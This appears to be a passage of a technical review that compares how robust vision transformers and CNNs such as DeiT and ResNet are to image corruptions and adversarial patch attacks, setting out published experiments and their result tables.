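For *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, and ResNet-50, a CNN with 25 million, for 100 epochs each on ImageNet alone. Clean accuracy was almost identical, at 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50. Size, data, training length and clean accuracy therefore can't explain a large robustness gap between these two models, which leaves the architecture and the rest of the training recipe as possible explanations.

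The recipes still differed at the start. ResNet-50 was trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a learning rate that dropped tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90, and no regularisation except weight decay. DeiT-S was trained with AdamW, a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve, and three augmentations: Mixup, CutMix and RandAug, which applies randomly chosen operations such as rotations and colour changes. Bai and colleagues left out some other parts of the DeiT recipe, including Random Erasing, to avoid over-regularising such a short run. They then applied parts of the DeiT recipe to ResNet-50 and checked which gaps closed.

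### A patch attack that pastes textures

For adversarial patches they used the Texture Patch Attack, which Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues designed in *PatchAttack* (2020) for an attacker who can only submit images and read the scores. The attacker crops the patch from a ready-made dictionary of 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, instead of computing it pixel by pixel.

Yang and colleagues built the dictionary with VGG19, an older CNN. They ran training images of each class through VGG19 and recorded which feature channels responded together. This summary keeps an image's texture and discards its layout. They masked out the regions that mattered little for classification, grouped the summaries into 30 clusters per class, and adjusted random noise until its summary matched the centre of a cluster.

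For each patch, a small network then chooses a texture, two coordinates for where to crop it, and two for where to paste the crop. The network learns by reinforcement, and its reward rises as the classifier's score for the correct label falls. If the classifier still labels the image correctly, another such network adds another patch. Bai and colleagues allowed four patches covering at most 10% of the image and counted any wrong label as a success.

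Under this attack, DeiT-S kept an accuracy of 47.7% and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, though the two models are equal in size and clean accuracy. The ResNet had trained without any of the three augmentations, so the 28-point gap was not clear evidence for attention. Bai and colleagues therefore retrained the ResNet with every combination of the augmentations.

| RandAug | Mixup | CutMix | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Lead of DeiT-S (points) |
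|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 76.9 | 19.7 | 28.0 |
| yes | no | no | 77.5 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| no | yes | no | 75.9 | 31.5 | 16.2 |
| no | no | yes | 77.2 | 49.1 | −1.4 |
| yes | yes | no | 75.7 | 31.7 | 16.0 |
| yes | no | yes | 76.7 | 52.4 | −4.7 |
| no | yes | yes | 77.1 | 39.8 | 7.9 |
| yes | yes | yes | 76.4 | 48.6 | −0.9 |

CutMix alone added 29.4 points to the ResNet's score, more than DeiT-S's original 28-point lead. The last row is the like-for-like comparison because both networks use the same three augmentations, and there DeiT-S trails by about one point. The best ResNet, trained with RandAug and CutMix, reached 52.4%.

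Because the table covers all eight combinations, the effect of each augmentation can be averaged over the four settings of the other two. The four ResNets with CutMix averaged 47.5% under attack and the four without it 26.8%, a difference of 20.7 points. The average difference was 4.2 points for RandAug and 1.5 for Mixup. Mixup's average is small because it added 11.8 points when used alone and 7.4 when added to RandAug, but lowered the score by 9.3 points when added to CutMix and 3.8 when added to CutMix and RandAug together. One possible reason for the drop is that training code often applies either Mixup or CutMix to a batch, so switching on Mixup leaves fewer batches with pasted rectangles.

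Why CutMix helps is a matter of conjecture. Besides pasting part of image B into image A, it mixes the two labels by area:

y = λ · y_A + (1 − λ) · y_B

where λ is the share of A that remains visible. If a piece of a cat photograph covers 10% of a dog photograph, the network has to answer 90% dog and 10% cat. A network that has learned this rule should let a pasted texture of the same size move its scores only a little, and the dog should stay on top. Bai and colleagues offered a looser version of this idea, that CutMix already exposes the network to occlusion and foreign image regions. Their table fits it but doesn't test it. Mixup blends whole images and pastes nothing, yet it added 11.8 points alone, so something other than practice with pasted regions must account for part of the gain. Random Erasing would have been a useful extra column, since it covers a region without adding evidence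 for another class.

There are reasons not to read too much into the 47.7%. Yang and colleagues reported success on more than 99% of images against several CNNs while changing about 3% of the image on average. In Bai and colleagues' runs, with up to 10% of the image available, even the unaugmented ResNet kept about a quarter of its clean accuracy. Their search was probably much weaker than it could have been, and a stronger one might not lower every model's score equally. The textures also come from a CNN's features, and Yang and colleagues tested them only on other CNNs, so they may work less well on a transformer for reasons unrelated to its robustness. Raising the number of patches from four to ten didn't change the ranking, with the best ResNet keeping 34.5% and DeiT-S 28.9%. But in the recipe-matched pairs that Gu and colleagues built, where the attacker optimised the patch's pixels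 against each model, the DeiTs were clearly weaker.

None of this affects the comparison among the eight ResNets, which share one architecture and faced the same attack. A small part of the gain may come from the learning-rate schedule, since the unaugmented model's clean accuracy matches that of the version trained with a stepped schedule, while the clean accuracies of several augmented models match those of versions trained with a cosine schedule. The experiment did not include a DeiT-S trained without CutMix, so the table doesn't show whether the transformer would have fallen as far as the ResNet.

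### Corruptions and altered images

Bai and colleagues tested the same two architectures on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, and this time changing the training recipe didn't remove the transformer's lead. The ImageNet-C column gives mean corruption error, where lower is better. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

| Model and recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (error) | Stylized-ImageNet |
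|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, own recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, cosine schedule | 77.4 | 3.3 | 56.9 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50, cosine schedule, AdamW | 76.4 | 3.1 | 59.3 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-50, complete DeiT-S recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, cosine schedule, SGD, RandAug + CutMix | 76.7 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 7.1 |
| ResNet-50, cosine schedule, SGD, RandAug + Mixup | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
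| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

Copying the complete DeiT-S recipe barely helped the ResNet, and AdamW made it worse on every test. The best ResNet kept SGD and adopted the cosine schedule, RandAug and Mixup. It still trailed DeiT-S by 5.9 points on ImageNet-A, 4.3 on ImageNet-C and 2.2 on Stylized-ImageNet. Bai and colleagues concluded that the recipe was not the main cause of the gap.

That conclusion understates the effect of the training recipe in the paper's own results. The gap shrank from 9.9 points to 4.3 on ImageNet-C and from 4.7 to 2.2 on Stylized-ImageNet, so the recipe accounts for more than half of it on both. Most of the gap remained only on ImageNet-A (5.9 of 9.0 points), which may be harder for ResNets by design.

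RandAug with CutMix, the recipe that did best against patches, left ImageNet-C error about where it had been without augmentation and lowered Stylized-ImageNet accuracy from 8.4% to 7.1%. So no single recipe was best for the ResNet on every test, and a study that tuned the CNN for one kind of attack could easily underrate it on another.

Three further experiments by Bai and colleagues bear on the half of the gap that remained:

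- In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher. A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-S had an ImageNet-C error of 54.2, against 55.6 without the teacher and 48.0 for the teacher itself. A DeiT-S taught by a ResNet-50 had 49.3, close to its usual score and far better than its teacher's 55.6. Each student ended up near the score typical of its own architecture.
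- In a hybrid, the convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 fed their output into a small DeiT. With 21 million parameters, it beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet, and did less well than the pure DeiT-S.
- In longer runs of 300 epochs, DeiT-S had an ImageNet-C error of 42.8 and ResNet-50 one of 50.3. DeiT-S was by then 1.8 points more accurate on clean images, so the group compared it with ResNet-101 instead, which is about as accurate and has twice the parameters. That cut the ImageNet-C gap from 7.5 points to 3.0 and the ImageNet-A gap from 10.4 to 1.6, but DeiT-S still led on both.

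Gu and colleagues found the same tendency with their own matched pairs. When they corrupted whole images at the highest severity, the fooling rate was 49.8% for ResNet-50 and 38.9% for DeiT-small. In the smaller pair the rates were 61.3% for ResNet-18 and 55.9% for DeiT-tiny.

So transformers still handle corruptions better than convolutional networks when both are trained the same way, at least when the comparison is with ResNets. The distillation and hybrid experiments link this lead to the architecture, but not to attention specifically, because a DeiT differs from a ResNet in many other parts.

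### Rebuilding the ResNet without attention

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) addressed that problem in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* Two of them had worked on the 2021 study, but they argued against its conclusion. They trained models of DeiT-S's scale with the full 300-epoch DeiT recipe and similar computation, at 4.1 to 4.8 billion operations per image. They then added transformer features other than attention to the CNN, one at a time.

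They started with four modernised ResNets, which, like ConvNeXt, apply each spatial filter to one channel at a time. These had the same clean accuracy as DeiT-S but were still much worse on corruptions. The table shows results for one of the four, ResNet-DW, with the smallest ConvNeXt and Swin for comparison.

| Network | Operations (billions) | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C (error) | ImageNet-R |
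|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 78.4 | 9.9 | 51.2 | 39.2 |
| DeiT-S | 4.6 | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 |
| ResNet-DW | 4.8 | 79.7 | 10.6 | 50.1 | 41.3 |
| ResNet-DW, 16×16 stem | 4.6 | 78.5 | 17.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-DW, 16×16 stem, 11×11 filters, fewer normalisation and activation layers | 4.5 | 79.4 | 18.6 | 42.3 | 45.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 4.5 | 82.1 | 18.9 | 41.6 | 47.2 |
| Swin-T | 4.5 | 81.4 | 15.5 | 48.4 | 41.3 |

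Changing the stem gave the biggest single gain. Replacing the ResNet's overlapping filters with the ViT's non-overlapping 16×16 ones cut the ImageNet-C error from 50.1 to 44.3, closing 5.8 of the 7.3 points that separated ResNet-DW from DeiT-S. It also lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points. A non-overlapping 4×4 stem gave no such gain, with an error of 51.2. A stem of stacked 3×3 filters kept clean accuracy at 79.6% but had an error of 48.4, so the benefit doesn't simply follow clean accuracy.

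Larger filters imitate the wide reach of attention. Wang and colleagues tried widths from 5 to 13 and found that robustness improved and then levelled off. They also removed two of the three activation layers and two of the three normalisation layers in each block, since transformer blocks have fewer of both. The position of the remaining layers matters a great deal. In one of the four designs, keeping only the activation after the second convolution gave 80.1% clean accuracy and an ImageNet-C error of 47.3, while keeping only the one after the first gave 67.8% and 65.0.

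With all three changes, the four CNNs had ImageNet-C errors between 40.9 and 42.3, all below DeiT-S's 42.8. Their averages over three training runs with different random seeds were 41.2 to 41.9, with standard deviations of up to 0.6, so the CNNs and DeiT-S are roughly equal on corruptions. On ImageNet-R the CNNs led by 4 to 7 points, far more than the variation between runs. On ImageNet-A they stayed behind, with 11.8% to 14.0% accuracy against 19.9% for DeiT-S. Larger test images (320 pixels a side) narrowed that gap, and the group guessed that this was because the objects in ImageNet-A tend to be small.

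Some of this success comes from selection, because Wang and colleagues chose the position of each layer using the same benchmarks on which they reported results, while DeiT-S received no such tuning. Their larger models also beat DeiT-B, with an ImageNet-C error as low as 35.1 against 37.9, but they trained those models with ConvNeXt's recipe, so the comparison again mixes the effects of recipe and architecture. They ran no patch attacks. A CNN with a 16×16 stem reads the image in the same separate squares as a ViT, so it would be useful to test whether it shares the ViT's weakness to patches that fill one of those squares.

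Comparing Swin-T with ConvNeXt-T also gives evidence against attention as the main cause. Swin-T uses attention in every block, yet its error of 48.4 is closer to the plain ResNet-DW's than to DeiT-S's. Its small 4×4 tokens would fit the finding about stems, but ConvNeXt-T also has a 4×4 stem and did better than DeiT-S, so coarse tokens can't be required. Pinto and colleagues likewise found that ConvNeXt-B beat the equally large Swin-B by 4.5 points on ImageNet-R and 1.4 on ImageNet-A when both were trained only on ImageNet.

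### Normalisation as a confound

Networks trained with the same recipe can still have different normalisation layers, because those layers are part of the network. A standard ResNet uses batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using statistics from the whole training batch. BiT replaces this with group normalisation and weight standardisation. A ViT uses layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector separately.

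The CIFAR-10 patch test of these two features by Gu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, also included a standard ResNet-18 and one with group normalisation alone. The full set of results is in the supplement to their paper, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?*:

| ResNet-18 variant | Clean accuracy (%) | Fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.4 | 35.9 |
| With weight standardisation | 93.6 | 51.3 |
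| With group normalisation | 92.0 | 52.6 |
| With both | 93.8 | 71.1 |

Weight standardisation alone added 15.4 points to the fooling rate, and group normalisation alone added 16.7. A network with both had a fooling rate of 71.1%, close to the 68.0% expected if the two effects were additive. Together they doubled the fooling rate with no change in the data, the number of layers or the use of convolution.

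This doubling is as large as many of the gaps that researchers have attributed to architecture family. If the CIFAR-10 result carries over to ImageNet, comparing ViT with BiT under patch attacks makes CNNs look more fragile than using the ordinary ResNets from Gu and colleagues' matched pairs would. The supplement doesn't explain the effect, and Gu and colleagues didn't claim to have covered all such factors.

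Normalisation matters less for corruptions, but it still has an effect. In the design by Wang and colleagues whose activation layers were described above, reducing the normalisation layers from three per block to one lowered the ImageNet-C error from 47.3 to 45.0 and raised ImageNet-R accuracy from 44.2% to 47.2%. For someone choosing a network, normalisation can count as part of the architecture because it comes with the network. Isolating the effect of attention requires holding normalisation fixed, which neither the comparison of DeiT-S with ResNet-50 nor the hybrid does.

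### What counts as a fair match

Pinto and colleagues objected to the whole approach of Bai and colleagues. They argued that cutting DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some of its regularisation brought it down to the ResNet's level and made it "underperform significantly". DeiT-S did lose about three points of clean accuracy (76.8% against 79.9%). In their view, the findings are therefore of little use to a practitioner who wants the most robust and accurate model and would never train a DeiT like that.

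Bai and colleagues wanted to know what causes the gap, so they changed one thing at a time and kept the rest fixed, even at values nobody would use in practice. Their 300-epoch runs, in which the transformer kept its lead on corruptions, partly answer the objection. The augmentation table can't be defended in the same way, because its DeiT-S had the reduced training. A fully trained DeiT-S might hold up better or worse against the texture patches. The table still shows that CutMix changes a ResNet-50's result by 29 points, a finding that doesn't depend on DeiT.

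The more damaging part of the objection is about the choice of CNN. A 2015 ResNet isn't the best convolutional network, and the transformers' lead on corruptions, which survived every change of training recipe, mostly disappeared once Wang and colleagues changed the ResNet's design.

Researchers also disagree about what "the same size" means. Pinto and colleagues pointed out that ConvNeXt-B has about a tenth of the parameters of the largest BiT and outperforms it almost everywhere, though both are CNNs. They tried two theoretical measures of a network's capacity, computed from its weights, but neither ranked models from different families in line with their accuracy. Bai and colleagues matched parameters and then, for the longer runs, clean accuracy, while Wang and colleagues matched operations. This choice can matter as much as the training recipe. At 300 epochs, the ImageNet-C gap was 7.5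 points against a ResNet of equal size and 3.0 against one of equal accuracy.

Equal treatment can also handicap a model at test time. For their main results, Pinto and colleagues prepared the test images in the same way for all 13 models, shrinking each to 256 pixels and cropping the central 224. When they switched to the preparation that the software library recommends for each model, the transformers' and ConvNeXts' scores hardly changed, but the largest BiT's clean accuracy rose from 78.2% to 84.5%. The smallest BiT went from 11.0% to 26.9% on ImageNet-A and overtook ViT-B/16, which had 23.3%. A likely reason is that BiT's developers had fine-tuned it on larger images. The common test procedure therefore partly caused the BiTs' low scores in the main comparison.

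Work from the past two years hasn't settled on a standard either. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. OpenAI trained the ViT and ResNet versions on the same dataset. The ViTs did substantially better than the ResNets on corruptions tailored to six application areas, but they were also substantially more accurate on clean images. Because the comparison matches training data but not clean accuracy, it leaves open how much of the ViTs' lead on corrupted images is separate from their lead on clean ones.

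*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of transformer failures, credits the matched comparison of DeiT-S and ResNet-50 with correcting earlier unfair comparisons. It also repeats Paul and Chen's 4.3-fold lead for the transformer on ImageNet-A and attributes it largely to self-attention, although their two models were trained with different recipes. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a study of corruption robustness, trains its CNNs with the standard PyTorch recipes, which for ResNet-50 means 90 epochs of SGD, and its ViT with DeiT's protocol. Its results therefore again don't separate the effect of architecture from that of recipe.

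## Patch attacks optimised against each model

The attacker in Bai and colleagues' experiment could only submit images and read the scores. An attacker who has the network's weights can adjust every pixel of the patch until the prediction changes. Four studies from 2021 and 2022 tested such attacks on both families. All four found that the standard ViT and DeiT are very vulnerable, but their results differ on how much more robust CNNs are.

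### How the attack works

Gu and colleagues used LaVAN, an attack that its designers had built for CNNs. For one image and one position, it works like this:

1. Overwrite the 16×16 pixels of one token with random noise.
2. Run the network on the altered image and compute the loss −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch's 768 colour values.
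4. Raise each value by 2/255 if that increases the loss, lower it by 2/255 otherwise, and clip the result to the displayable range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, up to 10,000 times.

A colour value can cross its full range in 128 steps, so 10,000 steps give the search plenty of time to change direction. The finished patch is specific to one image, network and position. Patches that work on many images, or when printed, need a different procedure.

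### Results on identically trained pairs

Gu and colleagues attacked their two matched pairs and averaged the fooling rate over 19,600 attacked images, which is what 100 images at each of the 196 token positions would give. For comparison, they also applied the 15 ordinary corruptions of ImageNet-C, at the highest severity, to randomly chosen tokens in 10,000 images. The table gives all fooling rates in percent.

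| Network | 32 tokens corrupted | 96 tokens corrupted | 160 tokens corrupted | 1 adversarial patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 43.4 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 77.1 | 87.2 |
| DeiT-small | 1.8 | 7.4 | 22.1 | 61.5 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.8 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 39.4 | 73.8 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| DeiT-tiny | 6.4 | 14.6 | 35.8 | 63.3 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 100 |

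One adversarial patch fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet-50 (61.5% against 30.6%). Random corruption on 96 tokens, about half the image, fooled ResNet-50 more often (18.2% against 7.4%). The training recipe can't explain either gap, because both networks in each pair were trained with the same one, including CutMix and Random Erasing.

DeiT-small was also easier to fool than ResNet-50 when the attacker had to force one particular wrong label, chosen at random. The fooling rate was 24.9% for DeiT-small and 7.4% for ResNet-50. Successful untargeted attacks took an average of 294 steps against DeiT-small and 455 against ResNet-50, out of 10,000 available. ResNet-50's lower fooling rate therefore probably doesn't come from stopping the search too early, though it could come from searches that got stuck.

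### What the patch does to attention

Gu and colleagues trace both results to self-attention. The key of a randomly corrupted token matches few queries, so the token gets little weight and the prediction depends mostly on the rest of the image. An attacker can shape the pixels until the token's key matches many queries, and the softmax then gives the patch a large weight in the average that updates every other token. According to their visualisations, a ResNet treats corrupted squares much like normal ones and doesn't shift its focus towards an adversarial patch.

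To measure the shift, they computed the gradient of the predicted class score with respect to every pixel, which roughly maps the pixels the prediction depends on. The patch covered 0.51% of the image, so it would contain about 0.51% of the total gradient if the gradient were spread evenly. It contained 0.55% on ResNet-50 and 2.21% on DeiT-small. The largest gradient value in the image was inside the patch in 0.25% of cases on ResNet-50 and 9.63% on DeiT-small. Attention rollout, which estimates each token's contribution by combining attention weights across layers, also showed DeiT's attention moving to the patch.

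These measurements show that attention moves to the patch when the attack works, but not that this movement causes the error, since any patch that changes the answer is likely to strongly influence it. Gu and colleagues have better evidence from training other architectures in the same setting and attacking them. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into tokens as DeiT does but has no attention, and its base version had a fooling rate of 31.4%, about the same as ResNet-50. Reading the image in separate squares is therefore not enough to make a network vulnerable to a patch that fills one square. This is reassuring for CNNs with a ViT-style stem, although nobody in these studies attacked one whose stem has 16×16 filters.

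Swin, which limits attention to small windows, was about as robust as the CNNs. Gu and colleagues suggest this is because a single patch can't dominate the attention of tokens outside its window. Swin's tokens are also much smaller than DeiT's, which may be part of the reason. LeViT, a hybrid that applies convolutions before its attention layers, was between the two families in robustness.

They also changed the attention itself. Their remedy, smoothed attention, divides the scores by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax:

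α_ij = exp(Z_ij / T) / Σ_k exp(Z_ik / T)

Here Z_ij is the score of token j for query i, and α_ij is the resulting weight. In the earlier example, one token with a score of 8 among 196 tokens with a score of 0 received 94% of the weight. With T = 2 it receives 22%. Smoothing made DeiT more robust to patches and rarely reduced clean accuracy. It also helped LeViT but had almost no effect on Swin, as expected if the vulnerability comes from a softmax over the whole image.

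Smoothing is less convincing as a defence. An attacker can restore the 94% by doubling the patch's score to 16, if the patch's pixels can produce a score that high. Gu and colleagues report no attack aimed directly at the scores of a smoothed network, so the improvement may partly reflect a loss function that wasn't designed to overcome smoothing.

### Where the patch sits

The ResNets' fooling rate depends heavily on the position of the patch. The supplement to *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?* gives the rate at each of the 196 positions. Averaged over the four corner tokens, it is 15% for ResNet-50 and 66% for DeiT-small. Over the four central tokens, it is 42% and 73%, which narrows the gap between the models from 51 points to about 30.

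Gu and colleagues concluded that patch position affects ResNets and ViTs differently because of their architectures, not because photographers usually put the subject in the middle. On images whose main object sits in a corner, ResNet-18 was still easier to fool with a patch near the centre, with fooling rates of about 56% for the four central positions and 40% for the corners. On images with a central object, DeiT-tiny's fooling rate stayed between 61% and 83% at every position. Pixels near the centre of a ResNet's input probably affect more of its internal values than pixels near the edge, while every token in a ViT can exchange information with every other from the first layer on.

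A study that always puts the patch in a corner will thus make CNNs look better than one that lets the attacker choose.

### Patch-Fool

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, let the attacker choose, and used the transformer's own attention to do so. Their attack first runs the clean image through the network. For each token j it adds up the attention weight that the token receives in the fifth layer, over all heads h and all querying tokens i:

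s_j = Σ_h Σ_i a_j(h, i)

The token with the largest sum becomes the patch. For CNNs, which have no attention weights, Fu and colleagues picked the square with the largest average gradient.

The attack then optimises the pixels for 250 steps. Besides the usual cross-entropy loss, it maximises the attention that the patch receives in every layer:

J = J_CE + α Σ_l J_ATTN(l)

J_ATTN(l) is the sum s for the patch's token in layer l, and α is 0.002. When the attention gradient conflicts with the cross-entropy gradient, the attack removes the conflicting part of the attention gradient. Without this correction, adding the attention term made the attack on DeiT-B much weaker, leaving 63.5% accuracy compared with 22.1% for the cross-entropy loss alone. With the correction, the attack left 19.0%.

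With the position chosen in this way and only the cross-entropy loss, DeiT-S kept 6.25% accuracy on 2,500 images and ResNet-50 kept 24.00%. In the larger pair, DeiT-B kept 22.1% and ResNet-152 kept 22.6%. Even with the complete attack on DeiT-B, the gap in the larger pair is under 4 points, so the transformer's disadvantage in this study depends a good deal on the pair compared.

The special treatment of attention also contributes less than one might expect. On DeiT-S, a patch at a random position already reduced accuracy to 7.4%. Choosing the position mattered more against ResNet-50, where it lowered accuracy from 31.6% to 24.0%. This fits the maps by Gu and colleagues, in which position matters much more for the CNN.

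### Fewer pixels and fainter changes

Fu and colleagues also limited what the attacker could change within the chosen token. Their sparse variant limits the number of pixels that may change, and learns which pixels to change and what colours to give them. Their mild variant lets every pixel in the token change, but only by a limited amount. The figures below are robust accuracies in percent with one token under attack.

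| Restriction | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of the image's pixels (about 25) | 69.0 | 57.0 |
| 0.10% (about 50) | 59.7 | 49.0 |
| 0.30% (about 150) | 26.8 | 30.7 |
| 0.40% (about 200) | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| all pixels, change up to 8/255 | 66.8 | 51.2 |
| all pixels, change up to 32/255 | 45.8 | 35.2 |
| all pixels, change up to 128/255 | 14.5 | 24.6 |
| no restriction | 6.3 | 24.0 |

The ranking reverses in both halves of the table. The transformer holds up better against a few pixels or faint changes and worse against many pixels or strong ones. Spreading the pixels out also helps the transformer relative to ResNet-50. With a fixed budget of 0.5% of the image, about 250 pixels, DeiT-S kept 7.9% and ResNet-50 kept 24.0% when all the pixels lay in one token. When the pixels were spread over 16 tokens, DeiT-S kept 1.4% and ResNet-50 kept 1.2%. When the attacker could place them anywhere,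 DeiT-S kept 3.6% and ResNet-50 kept 0.2%.

Fu and colleagues concluded that which family is more robust depends on the density and strength of the changes within a token. This makes sense because an attacker needs control over most of a token's pixels to push its key far enough to attract the other tokens' queries. Raising the perturbation limit above 128/255 barely reduces ResNet-50's accuracy any further, whereas DeiT-S keeps getting worse.

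But these were released models trained with different recipes. Clean accuracy was 76.2% for the official ResNet-50 and 79.5% for DeiT-S, so part of the transformer's lead in the easy rows may come from DeiT's heavier augmentation. Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on their matched pair. With changes of up to 8/255 in a single token, the fooling rate was 2.9% for ResNet-50 and 4.1% for DeiT-S. With a 32×32 patch, it was 20.9% and 38.7%. DeiT was weaker both times, although Fu and colleagues found it clearly stronger at the same limit.

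Another difference is that Fu and colleagues chose a vulnerable patch position for each image, while Gu and colleagues averaged over positions. Choosing the position hurts the ResNet more, so it could explain some of the disagreement. But the only matched comparison doesn't reproduce the reversal for faint patches, and no matched comparison exists for the sparse variant.

### Attacking the attention scores directly

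*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) argues that ordinary gradient attacks underestimate how vulnerable transformers are. A self-attention layer outputs A·V, the attention weights times the tokens' values. A patch can therefore change the output by changing its own value or by changing the weights, and by the product rule, the gradient is the sum of one term for each route. In trained ViTs and DeiTs, Lovisotto and colleagues found that the term for the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the term for the values in the early layers.

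Because of the softmax, an attacker following the gradient mostly changes the patch's value and leaves the attention weights almost as they were, even if a large change in the scores would give the patch most of the attention. If a token has attention weight a, the derivative of a with respect to the token's own score is a(1 − a), which is at most 0.25 and close to zero whenever a is near 0 or 1. With 197 tokens and evenly spread attention, a is about 0.005 and so is the derivative.

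The arrangement of queries and keys determines whether such a change is possible. Lovisotto and colleagues built a small artificial example in which the attacker controls one token and wants at least 95% of the queries to give it an attention weight of 0.99 or more. The attack needed smaller changes when the matrices that produce queries and keys had larger weights, when the vectors were longer, and when the average of the inputs was further from zero. The last condition separates queries and keys into two distant clusters. All the queries then lie in roughly the same direction from the keys, so moving one key towards them raises its score with nearly every query.

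Trained transformers meet these conditions. The largest singular value of the product of the query and key matrices is the most that the product can stretch a vector. In the first layer, it was 0.8 for an untrained ViT-B, 61 for the trained ViT-B and 175 for DeiT-B.

Their attack, Attention-Fool, therefore works on the scores before the softmax. For one head in one layer, it maximises

L = (1/n) Σ_j B(j, i*)

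where B(j, i*) is the score between query j and the patch's key i*, and n is the number of queries. A smooth version of the maximum combines the heads and layers, so the search can concentrate on whichever are easiest to fool. A second version of the loss uses only the query of the class token, from which the network reads the label. The attack adds either version to the cross-entropy loss. It also rescales queries and keys so that heads are comparable, and without this step it almost failed, leaving ViT-B with about 80% accuracy.

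Lovisotto and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with a 16×16-pixel patch optimised for 250 steps. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. Networks marked 384 take images of 384×384 pixels, so the patch covers 0.17% of the image. In the last two columns, the attacks on transformers use the class-token loss with momentum, which makes each step follow an average of recent gradients. ResNet-50 has no attention to target, so its entries in those columns use cross-entropy with momentum.

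| Network | Clean | Corner, cross-entropy | Corner, with momentum | Corner, strongest setting | Centre, same setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 31.1 |
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 |
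| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 58.8 | 41.7 | 40.6 | 45.9 |

Every transformer did worse than ResNet-50 when the patch was in the corner. Moving the patch to the centre lowered ResNet-50 to 31.1% but hardly changed the transformers, so DeiT-B-384 did better than ResNet-50 there. Higher resolution helped both transformer families, which is expected because the patch then covers a smaller share of the image.

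Much of the improvement over the basic attack came from momentum rather than the attention loss. On DeiT-T, momentum alone lowered accuracy from 19.8% to 1.5%, while the class-token loss without momentum lowered it only to 11.7%. The attention loss helped most against the two large ViTs. On DeiT-B-384 with a central patch, it made the attack slightly weaker, leaving accuracy at 45.9%, compared with 42.3% for momentum alone.

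Lovisotto and colleagues also tested Patch-Fool's attention loss, but with a different optimiser and without its method for choosing the patch position. This attack was weaker than one using cross-entropy alone, leaving ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy and DeiT-B with 52.9%. They attribute this to Patch-Fool maximising the attention weights after the softmax, where the gradient is tiny.

Smaller patches reduce accuracy less, but the difference is small on the weaker models. An 8×8 patch, which has a quarter of a token's area and covers 0.13% of the image, lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 85.0% to 50.1% and DeiT-B's from 82.0% to 65.3%.

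This explanation is in some tension with the findings of Gu and colleagues, whose plain cross-entropy attack visibly drew DeiT's attention to the patch. Both can be true if a gradient 20 times smaller still adds up over their 10,000 steps, compared with 250 here. In that case, the attention loss helps an attacker find the weakness in fewer steps, but cross-entropy alone can also find it.

### Searching over positions

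Croce and Hein supported that reading. They attacked DeiT-B with a patch fixed in the top-left corner, where Attention-Fool had left 13.1%, and brought it down to 0% without any attention loss. They used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the margin loss:

max over k ≠ y of z_k − z_y

Here z_y is the score of the correct label and z_k is the score of another label, before conversion to probabilities. Unlike cross-entropy, the margin loss doesn't become flat when a network is very confident in the right answer.

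DeiT-B's apparent advantage over ViT-B in the previous table (13.1% against 0.1%) disappeared under a better search. The two models have the same architecture, so the advantage had looked like a benefit of DeiT's training recipe. Lovisotto and colleagues had noticed that gradients through the attention weights tend to be smaller in DeiTs than in ViTs, so the recipe may have made the network harder to attack with gradients without making it more robust.

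Croce and Hein then also let the attacker search for the best position. Their greedy search considers all 365 positions per image where the patch covers exactly one token or is centred where four tokens meet. It optimises a patch at each position for 20 steps, keeps the 20% of positions of each type with the highest loss, and continues there for another 480 steps. The search takes roughly 42,000 gradient steps per image.

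On 1,000 images, the worst case over all positions left 0.0% accuracy for DeiT-S, 1.2% for ResNet-50 and 4.1% for XCiT-S. All three were released models with ordinary training. The gap between the first two nearly vanished because both ended up near zero, and the large advantage of ResNet-50 in the other studies mostly reflects restrictions on the attacker:

| Study | Position of the patch | Gradient steps per image | ResNet-50 (%) | Transformer (%) |
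|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovisotto and colleagues | top-left corner | 250 | 49.0 | 13.1 (DeiT-B) |
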